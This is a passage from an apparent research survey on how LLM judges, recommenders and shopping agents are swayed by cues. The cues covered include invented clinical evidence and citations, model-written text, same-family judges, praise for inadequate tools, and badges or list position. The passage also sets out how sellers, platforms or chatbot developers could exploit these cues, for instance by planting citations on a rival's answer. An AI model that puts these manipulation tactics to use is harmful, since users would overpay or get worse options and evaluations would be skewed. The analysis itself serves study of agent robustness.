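On average, the invented evidence helped as much as an extra 0.17 stars. A more extravagant version won 92.5% of GPT-4o-mini's choices and all of Gemini's, but only 8.8% of Claude's. Claude seems to discount claims that sound too good, so the exaggeration lost the seller the gain from the milder version. The test cannot show whether such claims also make Claude choose a brand less often than it would without them, because the brand started at 4% and its share could hardly fall.

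Calling all of this a bias, as Chu and Hou do, is misleading, because a real clinical trial would be an excellent reason to prefer one cream over another. An invented trial is therefore a false claim about fit, which somebody has to check.

The same problem affects one test in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, by Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They asked models to pick the best of several job applicants and gave a weaker one a false MIT degree or a false leading role at Google. They treat the applicant's quality as unchanged, but education and experience are two of their three criteria for quality. Their test with scientific papers is cleaner, because a famous laboratory's name on a manuscript does not improve the work.

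An earlier study seems to point the other way. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models web pages that disagreed about a controversial question. The models relied mostly on how relevant a page was to the question and largely ignored whether it contained scientific references.

The two results are compatible. On a controversial question, both sides can cite studies, so references are weak evidence of who is right. In the skincare test, only one of ten otherwise identical products came with evidence, and that evidence addressed what the customer wanted. The models in the two tests are also about two years apart. Filandrianos and colleagues' mixed results for authority fit this explanation too, since their products already differed in price and rating, which gave the models other reasons to choose. Scientific-sounding text probably wins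 when it is the only relevant difference between the options, and there is less evidence that it wins otherwise.

### Citations that now count against an answer

Lukassen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues in which fake references swayed both language models and people in an answer's favor.

For the October 2026 tests, GPT-4-Turbo invented a book, a web address and a quotation from a famous person for each of 150 pairs of answers. The table shows how often the judges chose the better answer.

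| Judge | No citation | Citation on the worse answer | Citation on the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59% | 47% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 75% | 48% |
| Median judge of 2026 | 67% | 89% | 31% |
| Median typed decision model | 66% | 81% | 41% |

GPT-4o already penalizes the answer with the citation, and the judges of 2026 do so more strongly. Their choices depend more on which answer has the citation than on which is better. This habit produces both their 89% in the middle column and their 31% in the last one, so the 89% doesn't show that they judge well. The most extreme is GPT-6.1 Sol, which goes from 94% to 27%, close to the scores of a judge that rejects every answer with a citation.

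Quotations hurt the better answer most. When it contained one, the median typed decision model changed 35% of its verdicts, compared with 24% for a book and 22% for a web address. A famous person's name can therefore make a judge less likely to choose an answer, even though it makes an agent such as GPT-4.1 more likely to choose a tool. One reason may be that a judge can detect when a quotation is absurd or out of place.

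### Planting a cue on a rival

A cue that lowers an answer's chance of winning could help an author who can add it to a rival's answer. Suppose an author has the worse of two answers. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, adding an invented citation to it would raise its chance of winning from 41% to 53%. With the median judge of 2026, the same citation would lower its chance from 33% to 11%. If the author could put a citation on the rival's answer instead, the author's chance would rise to 69%.

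Most authors cannot edit a rival's text, so this matters mainly for those who control how both options appear. A company that publishes a comparison between its own chatbot and a competitor's assembles the judge's prompt. It could add false sources to the competitor's answers, which would be fraud, or ask the competitor's chatbot to include its sources, which would look fair. Nobody has yet tested whether real sources have the same effect.

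Platforms can influence choices more easily, because they can add notices to any listing. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the shopper, a low-stock notice reduces a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to 7.3%. A platform could show such notices only on its competitors' products, and every notice could be true.

Customer reviews are another way to influence an agent's choice, since they let outsiders put text on a rival's page. None of these experiments included planted reviews, so it is unknown whether an agent would penalize the product for them. If agents do, a platform that punishes sellers for invented evidence will first have to find out who wrote the reviews.

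## Do models choose text written by models?

Besides adding endorsements or citations, an author can have a language model write the whole description without changing the facts. In experiments with models from 2023 to 2025, the models usually chose the product, paper or job applicant whose description a language model had written, and in most comparisons they did so more often than people did. The evidence that a model favours its own text over another model's is much weaker.

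Researchers often discuss four different preferences together as self-preference, and an author would exploit each one differently.

| What the model prefers | How an author could use it |
|---|---|
| Text by any language model over text by a person | Have a model rewrite the text |
| Its own text over text by other models | Find out which model will choose, and let that model write |
| Text by its own family, such as another version of Llama | Use any model from the same family |
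| Text with a label that names it as the author | Claim that the model wrote the text |

### Products, papers and films

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested the first preference in *AI–AI bias*. They collected human descriptions of 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) wrote descriptions of the same items. Each model also had to choose between the human version and a model's version, as an assistant would when recommending a product to buy or a paper to cite. Both texts described the same item, so neither option was a better fit. Every pair appeared in both orders.

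The models wrote from different material for each kind of item. For products, GPT-4 first turned the human text into a list of features, and the models wrote from that list. For papers, they received everything except the abstract and had to write abstracts about as long as the human ones, because otherwise theirs were two to three times as long. For films, they received only the title and year, so the human and model summaries could cover different parts of the plot.

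Preferring model-written text would not be a bias if that text were better. Laurito and colleagues therefore asked people to choose too, without telling them who had written what. The table shows how often the models and the people each chose the model's version.

| Item | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
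| Papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

The gap is widest for products, at 53 points, where people mostly preferred the human text. The comparison with people is in one respect the weakest part of the evidence, because only 13 research assistants took part, six for each kind of item, and they could also say that they had no preference. A different group might well close the gaps for papers and films, but it is less likely to close the gap for products.

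Position bias may also have made the models' preference for model-written text look weaker than it is. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a model that picks whatever comes first in 80% of cases and picks the model-written text in 90% of the rest. If each pair were shown in both orders, it would choose the model-written text only 58% of the time.

### A shared taste

Because the same five models wrote and chose, the data can also show whether each model favoured its own text. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the 21,828 valid choices to find out. Let $y_{ij}$ be the share of choices in which model $j$ picks text by model $i$ over the human text. Then

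$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma\,[i = j] + e_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ is the models' shared tendency to choose text by $i$, $b_j$ is $j$'s tendency to choose model-written text in general, and $e_{ij}$ is noise. The premium $\gamma$ applies only when a model judges its own text. With five writers and five choosers, $\gamma$ equals the average share for a model's own text minus the average share for the other models' texts.

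For products, the models chose their own text over the human text in 78.8% of cases and chose other models' text over it in 77.5%, an advantage of 1.3 points for their own. The advantage was −1.0 points for papers and 5.4 for films. Across all three it was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. To see how easily chance could produce this, Żatuchin reassigned the five choosers to the five writers in all 120 possible ways. In 17 of them, the advantage was at least as large.

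The shares vary far more than they would if every choice were independent. When GPT-3.5 chose between GPT-4's film summaries and the human ones, it picked GPT-4's in 54% of valid choices in one run, 66% in another and 70% in a third, with the share rising as more of its answers were invalid. Differences of that size can look like self-preference when a model judges its own text, and an analysis that treated every choice as independent would have found a clear premium, mainly in the films.

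The reanalysis had a 97% chance of detecting a 5-point premium across the three kinds of item, so a large premium is unlikely, but it could easily have missed a premium of 2 or 3 points. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and so has a commercial interest in the question, though anyone can check the result against the public data. The five models are also old, and agents of late 2026 may behave differently.

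The models clearly tend to prefer the same writers. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones in 77 to 95% of cases, and GPT-3.5's in 55 to 76%. Within each kind of item, the gap between the most and least popular writers was 18 to 26 points, many times the advantage models gave their own text.

### Résumés

An employer may well screen applicants with the same model they used to write their résumés. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) used 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were in wide use. They removed each opening summary, had several models write a new one from the rest of the résumé, and asked each model to choose between its own summary and the human one, with the candidate's experience unchanged.

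Bias here is the share of choices that go to the model's own text minus the share that go to the other text, so it is 100% for a model that always picks its own text and 0% for one with no preference. Before any adjustment for quality, eight of nine models had a positive bias, ranging from 26% to 98%.

Xu and colleagues then adjusted for quality in two ways. The first was a conditional logit like the one used for the mock shop, with added terms for length, tone, grammar and how closely each summary matched the rest of the résumé. If $\beta_1$ is what remains as the advantage of the model's own text, the adjusted bias is

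$$\frac{e^{\beta_1}}{1 + e^{\beta_1}} - \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta_1}}$$

For the five larger models, this bias was between 67 and 82%. GPT-4o's was the highest, which means it would choose its own summary over a human one of equal measured quality about 91% of the time. For the second adjustment, 18 people compared summaries without knowing who had written them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summary even when these people preferred the human one.

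Both adjustments are imperfect, because counting pronouns and long words measures only part of what makes a summary good, and only three people judged each kind of comparison. But the result also held, though more weakly for some models, when the models polished the human summary instead of writing a new one.

The title calls this self-preference, but comparisons with human text don't show whether a model prefers its own text or any model's text. Comparisons between models do, and the preferences they show are much smaller and go in both directions. After the statistical adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries by 15.5 points over Llama's and by 12 over GPT-4o's. Llama had little preference for its own, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's. Using the human verdicts instead, Xu and colleagues found no significant self-preference between models. Most of the 67 to 82% is therefore probably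 due to the same preference for any model's text that appeared with products.

Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in 24 occupations to estimate how a model's preference for its own writing would affect applicants. Each pool contained two résumés from each of five candidates, one written by a human and one with a summary written by the evaluating model. The model had to shortlist four of the ten. Xu and colleagues report that résumés with the model's own summaries were 23 to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation, and that the advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting. The simulation shows what an applicant may lose by writing without a model, but not what they may lose by using a different model from the evaluator, because no pool included résumés from other models.

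### Good models write good answers

Self-preference is harder to measure when both answers come from models, because a strong model that judges its own answers against a weak model's should usually choose its own. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the judge's verdicts with "gold" judgments, the majority verdict of three other models. It measures self-preference as the share of wins the judge gives its own answers minus the share the gold judgments give them.

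Comparing a model's verdicts with gold judgments can reverse a conclusion about self-preference. When Qwen2.5-72B compared its answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B, it gave itself 52.3% of the wins, slightly fewer than the 54.5% it won under the gold judgments. Llama gave Qwen only 50.0%, so without the gold judgments, at least one of the models would seem to prefer its own answers.

Gold judgments from models have their own weakness, because any preference the gold judges share counts as quality. Chen and colleagues compared the gold judgments with human verdicts on 100 pairs and found agreement on 74. The measure is suited to detecting a preference peculiar to one judge, but would miss one that all the judges share.

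Small models appeared to be by far the most biased. Qwen2.5-0.5B overrated its own answers by 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 for Qwen2.5-14B. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, offer a simpler explanation for such results: a weak judge may be unable to tell which answer is better. Let $A$ be the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer really is better, $S_1$ how often it chooses its own answer in those pairs, and $S_0$ how often it does so in the others. The bias that Chen and colleagues measure is then

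$$\text{bias} = (1 - A)\,S_0 - A\,(1 - S_1)$$

Suppose a judge chooses between answers by tossing a coin, and its own answers are better in only 10% of pairs. Its bias is $0.9 \times 0.5 - 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.40$, or 40 points, even though a coin toss favors neither answer.

Roytburg and colleagues therefore look at pairs in which the judge's answer was the worse one, and replace it with an answer by another model that was also worse. If the judge still chooses the worse answer as often, its authorship made no difference. Only the excess for its own answer counts as self-preference:

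$$\Delta = P(\text{picks its own worse answer}) - P(\text{picks another model's worse answer})$$

On the same kind of questions that Chen and colleagues used, Qwen2.5-0.5B chose its own worse answers 49.8% of the time and other models' worse answers 50.0% of the time, so its apparent preference for its own answers was guessing.

Some larger judges do have a bias that guessing cannot explain. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B chose its own wrong answers in 65.4% of cases, 23.3 points more often than other models' wrong answers. For Qwen2.5-72B, the difference was 19.3 points. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that large models are less biased overall. A large model writes the worse answer less often, so it has fewer chances to favour its own worse answer.

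### The figure of 90%

The number others repeat most readily from this work is also the least clear. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites Roytburg and colleagues for the claim that a judge's uncertainty accounts for almost 90% of observed self-preference. They do write this in their introduction, giving the figure as 89.6%, but in their abstract the same figure seems to describe the share of self-preference found in the cases that remain statistically significant, which is almost the opposite.

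Their published results suggest a third meaning. They list 50 combinations of a judge and a dataset, excluding four with news summaries, and show how far the measured bias falls in each after comparison with other models' answers. The unweighted average of these relative falls is 89.6%. For Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU, for instance, the bias falls from 65.4 to 23.3, a relative fall of 64%.

In 16 of the 50 combinations, the fall is more than 100% because the judge chose other models' worse answers more often than its own. These cases raise the average and offset judges that do favour themselves. Counting each as 100% would lower the average to about 85%. The starting figure also includes every vote for the judge's own worse answer, including ordinary mistakes that few people would call self-preference.

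The 90% is thus a fair summary of how much one older measure exaggerated the bias on average, but the share of the bias that is real can be more than a tenth in a particular judge. About half of the results remained statistically significant, and several of the remaining biases are large enough to decide many close comparisons.

### "Your own selection"

Chae and colleagues avoided differences in writing by having models judge selections of text that no model had written. They gave ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a list of 200 one-sentence story ideas and asked each to select the 20 most useful, 30 times over. The same ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities. Each model had recognisable habits of selection, and a simple program could match about half of the selections to the right model, compared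 with 10% by chance.

When the judges were not told who had made a selection, seven of the ten scored their own selections higher on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points on the seven-point scale, but nearly all the other judges also rated its selections highly. Chae and colleagues adjusted for how good each model's selections were and how strict each judge was, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. The average self-preference then fell to 0.003 points. With those two judges included, it was 0.18 points, but no longer significant once the analysis allowed each judge to have its own bias.

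That last analysis also found large differences between the judges, so an average near zero doesn't rule out self-preference in some of them. The design also removes prose style, so it cannot detect a preference that depends on style.

In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues labeled each selection for the judges with only the words "your own selection" or "another language model". Some labels were true and others were false. They used selections that a judge had scored about equally when it did not know the source.

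| Who made the selection | Score with "your own selection" | Score with "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by more than 0.4 points, while the true source made almost no difference. Six judges raised their scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for selections labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for selections labelled as their own, GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for those labelled as another model's, and Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores with either label.

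The effect also appeared in research proposals, though it was smaller and depended on which quality was being scored. On a ten-point scale, labeling a proposal as the judge's own work raised its overall score by 0.20 and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial*, a medical study from November 2026, is hard to reconcile with these findings. Each of its judges ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, even without knowing who had written it. Showing the models' names reduced the bias by about 8%, whereas Chae and colleagues' results would suggest an increase. The studies differ in two ways that may matter. The medical judges read full answers, so prose style could influence them. They also saw model names, which may carry a reputation, instead of being told that the work was their own.

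### Model families

A judge may also favour text by a related model, such as a smaller or older one from the same developer. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open model families compare answers from all four families, with each pair shown in both orders. No judge saw its own answers.

A sound measure of this bias compares how different judges rate the same answers. Comparing one judge's support for different families can hide the bias, because some families write weaker answers. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% support, about the same as its average for the other families, which makes it seem impartial. But Yi's answers were the weakest in the test, and the other judges gave them only 42.1%. The table shows the support for each family's answers, with the difference in percentage points computed before rounding.

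| Family of the answers | Judge from the same family | Other judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

All four differences are statistically significant, and adjusting for human verdicts on a subset of the answers did not reduce the effect. The effect may be larger than the table shows, because Awuni and colleagues counted a pair as a draw if the judge changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. This happened in 55% of the pairs, and any preference for a relative in those pairs was left out of the results.

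Other results are mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, judges favoured answers from their own family about as much as their own answers. The judges in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) showed smaller effects. Compared with the other judges, Gemma favoured its family by 3.8 points and Llama by 2.6, while Qwen was 2.8 points less favourable to its own family. Żatuchin found no sign of a family effect between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but a single pair of related models is too little to detect one.

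### Recognition or familiarity?

One possible cause is that a model recognises its own text and scores it higher for that reason. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that models better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more. Chae and colleagues' experiment with labels shows that information about authorship can change a score. But self-recognition cannot explain why a model prefers other models' text to a person's.

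The evidence from summaries has also weakened. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test on two sets of news articles, GPT-4 chose its own summaries 47 to 49% of the time when they were worse, but chose other models' worse summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more often. Żatuchin also cites two studies which found that models did not consistently recognise their own text.

The other main explanation is familiarity. A language model assigns a probability to each word, or part of a word, given the text before it. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts a text of $n$ such pieces:

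$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \ln p_k\right)$$

The perplexity is 4 if every piece has a probability of one quarter, and 2 if every piece has a probability of one half. Text with low perplexity is easy for the model to predict, as its own text usually is. Wataoka and colleagues (2024), also cited by Żatuchin, found that judges gave higher scores to text with low perplexity, regardless of who wrote it.

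Awuni and colleagues found that answers from the judge's own family had an average log-probability of −0.69 in their panel, compared with −1.38 for the others (perplexities of about 2 and 4). When they added predictability to their statistical model, the estimated family effect fell by 61%. They warn against reading the 61% as the share that familiarity causes, because good writing may also be easier to predict.

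Familiarity could also explain why models share a preference for model-written text. Models learn from much of the same material, so one model's prose may be easy for another to predict. But nobody has reported the perplexity of Laurito and colleagues' descriptions, and their data alone cannot confirm this explanation.

Chae and colleagues argue against familiarity as an explanation, since their judges did not favour their own habits of selection in the blind test. But every selection came from the same 200 sentences, so the test could not show whether judges favour predictable prose. When Chen and colleagues changed the prose by having another model rewrite both answers in the same "attractive" style, the bias of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Familiarity could explain this drop, but so could self-recognition, because a new style also makes a text harder to recognise.

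A judge could also favour its own answer because it repeats its own mistake. If a model has wrongly learned that a drug is safe in pregnancy, it may write this in its answer and later mark the answer as correct. This could happen even if the judge neither recognises its own text nor prefers its style. Repeated mistakes are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Roytburg and colleagues obtained similar results when they compared the judge's wrong answer only with answers by other models that made the same mistake. An experiment that changed how predictable a text is, while keeping its content and quality the same, would test the effect of familiarity more directly.

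### What an author can do with this

Having a model rewrite a listing is the best supported of the four approaches. It takes one request, without the repeated edits of generative engine optimisation, and the author doesn't need to know which model will choose. But in Laurito and colleagues' test, models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 89% of the time and people chose them only 36% of the time, so a seller whose listing is read by both could lose more from the rewrite than it gains. The advantage should also shrink as more sellers do the same.

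Guessing the evaluator's model helps much less than picking a model whose writing is generally preferred. In the product tests, matching the writer to the evaluator would have gained an author about a point on average, while picking GPT-4 instead of the least popular writer gained around 20, whichever model was the evaluator. Matching can even hurt, since an applicant who knew that GPT-4o would read the résumé would have done better with a summary by DeepSeek-V3 than with one by GPT-4o.

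The family effect is more useful to someone who can choose the judge. A developer publishing a comparison of chatbots could pick a judge from its own family and gain a few points without changing its chatbot. Awuni and colleagues note that their average effect of 6.7 points is larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent entries in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public ranking. The two scales differ, so this doesn't show that any rankings would change, but it is a good reason to ask who chose the judge and to prefer a panel of judges from different families.

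Claiming that the evaluator wrote a text is the tactic with the least evidence behind it. The labels worked when experimenters put them in the judge's instructions, which an outside author normally cannot edit. None of these studies tested whether the same claim would affect a judge's choice if it appeared inside a product description or a résumé. The claim is more likely to matter when the system itself supplies it, for example when a model drafts several answers, gets them back labeled as its own, and must choose between them and an answer from elsewhere.

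## Can a worse option beat a better one?

A worse option can win, though less easily than the experiments with equal options might suggest. A cue harms the user when it outweighs a real difference in fit, such as a limit that is too low or a price that is too high, but not when both tools would serve the user equally well. In recent experiments, agents usually chose correctly when the difference was obvious, but often chose wrongly when they had to work it out or when it appeared only on a page they had not opened.

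### Praise for a tool that cannot do the job

Wang tested this by adding praise to the worse of two tools. In one test, the user asks for the weather in Nairobi, and the praised tool covers only the United States while the other covers the whole world. In another, a newsletter has to reach 120 subscribers in one message, but the praised tool can email only 3 recipients.

In eight applications, one of the tools had the wrong region or language. GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini never picked it, with or without praise. But when a tool was inadequate because of a numeric limit, all four kinds of praise together raised nano's picks of it from 16% to 51% and mini's from 0% to 21%. A single superlative raised these rates to 39% and 20%.

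Wang separated the two kinds of limit only after seeing the data, so the split needs a fresh test. In the held-out applications, nano's picks of the inadequate tool rose from 5% to 31%, which gives the split some support, but mini never picked it. The table shows how often each model picked the inadequate tool without praise and with all four kinds of praise. Each figure comes from 40 trials, and the last two rows are the held-out applications.

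| The user needs | Inadequate and adequate limits | Nano | Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 300 MB file | 5 MB, 2 GB | 50% → 80% | – |
| 15 web sources | 5, 20 | 8% → 68% | 0% → 43% |
| 40 people at a meeting | 5, 100 | 5% → 35% | 0% → 0% |
| 120 email recipients | 3, 500 | 0% → 20% | – |
| A 5-minute program run | 10 seconds, 30 minutes | 8% → 50% | 0% → 0% |
| 250,000 rows of data | 1,000, 10 million | 3% → 13% | 0% → 0% |

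Wang conjectures that praise does the most damage when comparing the options takes more than reading one number. To choose a tool for the 300 MB file, the model has to know that 2 GB is more than 300 MB, and nano got this wrong half the time even without praise. In web search, the shortfall is small, and a model might treat five sources as a partial answer. In the meeting example, nano still failed in 35% of trials, even though the limit was in the same unit as the request and far too low. This counts against the conjecture, but six applications are too few to establish the cause.

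Nano tends to pick the second option in such pairs, so the order strongly affected how often it made these errors. The published figures imply that it picked the praised but inadequate tool in about 86% of trials when that tool came second and about 15% when it came first.

What the user says may matter too. Praise hardly helped tools that demanded unnecessary access to personal data, adding at most about 3 points. But in those requests the user said outright that the task needed no personal data, whereas in the newsletter request the user never said to check the number of recipients.

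Larger models can also choose the worse option. In Wang's earlier, exploratory tests, models chose between two tools for a task that called for broad coverage. One tool returned 10 search results, and the other had a sales text but returned at most 5. GPT-5.4-mini picked the smaller tool in every trial, DeepSeek-V3 in 98%, o4-mini in 75% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 28%. This is a milder mistake than failing to send a newsletter, because five results are still of some use. Claude was also the only one of the four to pick a tool with the wrong coverage, in 18% of trials.

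### One plainly better product

Agents can also miss the better option when nobody is praising the worse one. Allouah and colleagues filled their mock shop with eight identical listings, then made one slightly cheaper or slightly better rated. The table shows how often the agent failed to choose that listing. An agent that picked at random would fail 87.5% of the time.

| Model | 1% cheaper | 5% cheaper | 10% cheaper | Rating 0.1 higher |
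|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 36.8% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 6.5% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 5.6% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Models mostly make fewer errors as the gap between the options grows. When the eight ratings varied between 3.0 and 4.5 stars, the models failed to choose the highest-rated option 7.3% of the time for GPT-4o, 6.0% for GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models do better on price, but not always on ratings. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the higher-rated option four times as often as its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7.

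The agents had to explain their choices, and Allouah and colleagues read the explanations from cases where an agent didn't choose the best product. Some agents described all eight products as identical, apparently overlooking the difference. Others named the best product but picked another without giving a reason. A third group dismissed the best product's advantage, for example by calling its lower price a display error or preferring the "standard" price. These explanations may not describe what determined the choices.

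A shopper who misses a 1% discount loses 1%, so most of these errors cost shoppers little. They matter more to the seller, who cut the price and still didn't get the sale.

### What a cue is worth in money

A cue does more than break ties if it lets a seller charge more and still sell just as often. For Claude Sonnet 4, the platform's "Overall Pick" badge allowed a 92% higher price, and the same formula gives a larger figure for a place in the top row. Moving there from the bottom row adds 1.224 to a product's score. With the price coefficient of −1.623, the possible price increase is $e^{1.224/1.623} - 1 \approx 1.13$, or 113%. The table compares the top row with two legitimate advantages.

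| Advantage | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 113% | 91% | 17% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 35% | 67% | 28% |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

The largest of these figures go beyond what the experiment tested. Allouah and colleagues multiplied each product's usual price by a random factor. This factor was between about 0.56 and 1.8 in 95% of cases and above 2 in only about 1%. The formula also assumes that doubling a price always has the same effect, whatever the product and its rivals.

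In the same study, a test with identical listings shows how misleading predictions from these coefficients can be. The coefficients for Claude Sonnet 4 predict that a 10% discount on one of eight identical products would raise its share of the choices from 12.5% to only about 14%, because position would still dominate. In fact, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the discounted product every time. A discount decides the choice when price is the only difference between the products, but a place in the top row can outweigh the same discount when they also differ in brand, rating and features.

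Buecheler and colleagues measured how large a price increase a cue could offset, without using such a formula. They showed a model two matched products, added one sentence to one of them, and raised that product's price in steps until the model chose it only half the time. With GPT-4o, a neutral sentence and a claim to be the best-selling model with over 10,000 customers each won nearly every choice at equal prices. But the neutral sentence offset a price increase of only 2.0%, while the best-seller claim offset 12.9%, or about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones. A notice that only a few were left won 95% of choices at equal prices but offset just 1.6%. A cue that nearly always wins between equal options may therefore stop winning when its option is even slightly worse.

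The table shows the premium for three of these sentences. Jev, as before, is a typed decision model.

| Sentence | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number one, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.1% | 15.4% |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" | 22.3% | 7.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last row is the clearest case of a user paying more for nothing. The two products had the same return rate, which the rival's description gave as "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", but GPT-4o still accepted a price 22% higher. The first two sentences in the table carry some information if they are true. The experts' relevance affected the price GPT-4o accepted, since a recommendation by audio experts raised it by only 1.9% for a coffee machine, while one from experts suited to the product raised it by 21.6%.

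First place in the list was worth a price premium of at most 3.2% with the models that react strongly to price. This is far below the 113% from the mock shop, though the models and the number of products also differ. The premium was 14% with GPT-4o mini and more than 80% with Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B. Nova Micro hardly reacts to price: it chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when the difference was 10%. Even a weak cue appears to be worth a lot of money with such a model, so a high premium can mean either a strong cue or an agent that responds little to price, and the user overpays in both cases.

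These premiums are rough estimates. They come from six pairs of products in each of two categories, and rewording the task changed the larger premiums by up to about 8 points.

### Agents compared with people

People can be swayed by sales talk too, so an agent might still be the better shopper. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave people and agents the same choices. Their program, ABxLab, sits between a website and an agent and edits each page before the agent sees it. They opened two products in separate browser tabs and told the agent to put the best one in the cart. Sometimes one product had an extra line, such as "This product is a best seller!" Across more than 80,000 trials with 17 models, they measured how much each difference between the products raised a product's chance of being chosen. Thirty people each made 50 choices from the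 same pairs.

The table shows the effects in points for some of the models. In the last column, the two products had the same rating and price.

| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Extra line | Extra line, equal rating and price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.2 | 32.4 | 30.0 | 57.2 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
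| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | – |

Most agents reacted several times as strongly as people did. Cherep and colleagues call all of these reactions biases, but users would mostly want an agent to prefer cheaper and better-rated products. The low human figures for rating and price don't show that people shopped better, since they may have cared about other features or been inattentive in a paid online study. With only 30 participants, the extra line was the only influence whose effect on people was clearly above zero.

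The extra lines are also mixed, and some give good reasons to buy. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" halves the price per item. The most effective line named the product as the top pick of Wirecutter, a review site, which would be a good reason to buy it if it were true. The best-seller line was the third most effective. The comparison with people is therefore good evidence that agents respond more strongly than people do to what a page says, but weaker evidence that they make worse choices.

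The last two columns are more useful for judging the harm. The extra line moved GPT-5 by 13 points when the products differed in rating and price, and by 53 when they did not. Likewise, order had a clear effect on 4 of the 17 models with the original pairs, and on 13 once rating and price were equal. So for the newer and larger models, cues mattered mainly when the products had the same rating and price. Some small models were exceptions. GPT-4.1 nano preferred the product it saw first by 89 points even with the original pairs, and neither ratings nor prices clearly affected its choices.

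Cherep and colleagues found that agents' choices depended heavily on which product was cheaper or better rated, but very little on the size of the difference. Many agents seemed to compare ratings first, then prices, and to consider the extra line last. An agent that strictly followed such a rule would pay 50% more for a product rated 91% instead of 90%. A seller could exploit this with a tiny advantage in the attribute the agent checks first.

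Users' stated preferences changed the order of these checks. When six of the models were told that the user was on a tight budget, price dominated their choices. When they were told that the user did not trust expert recommendations, those recommendations had almost no effect. Cherep and colleagues write that these preferences acted "almost like hard rules". Allouah and colleagues found something similar when an instruction to put price first changed Claude Sonnet 4's price coefficient from −1.740 to −5.644. Even if the top row kept its full effect on the score, it would then offset a price rise of about 24% instead of 113%.

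A rule about what the user values can also help a seller. Agents told that their user valued expert recommendations chose the recommended product almost every time, even when it cost more or had a lower rating. A seller could therefore win such a user's purchase by writing that experts recommend its product, unless the agent checks the claim.

### Better products that the agent never finds

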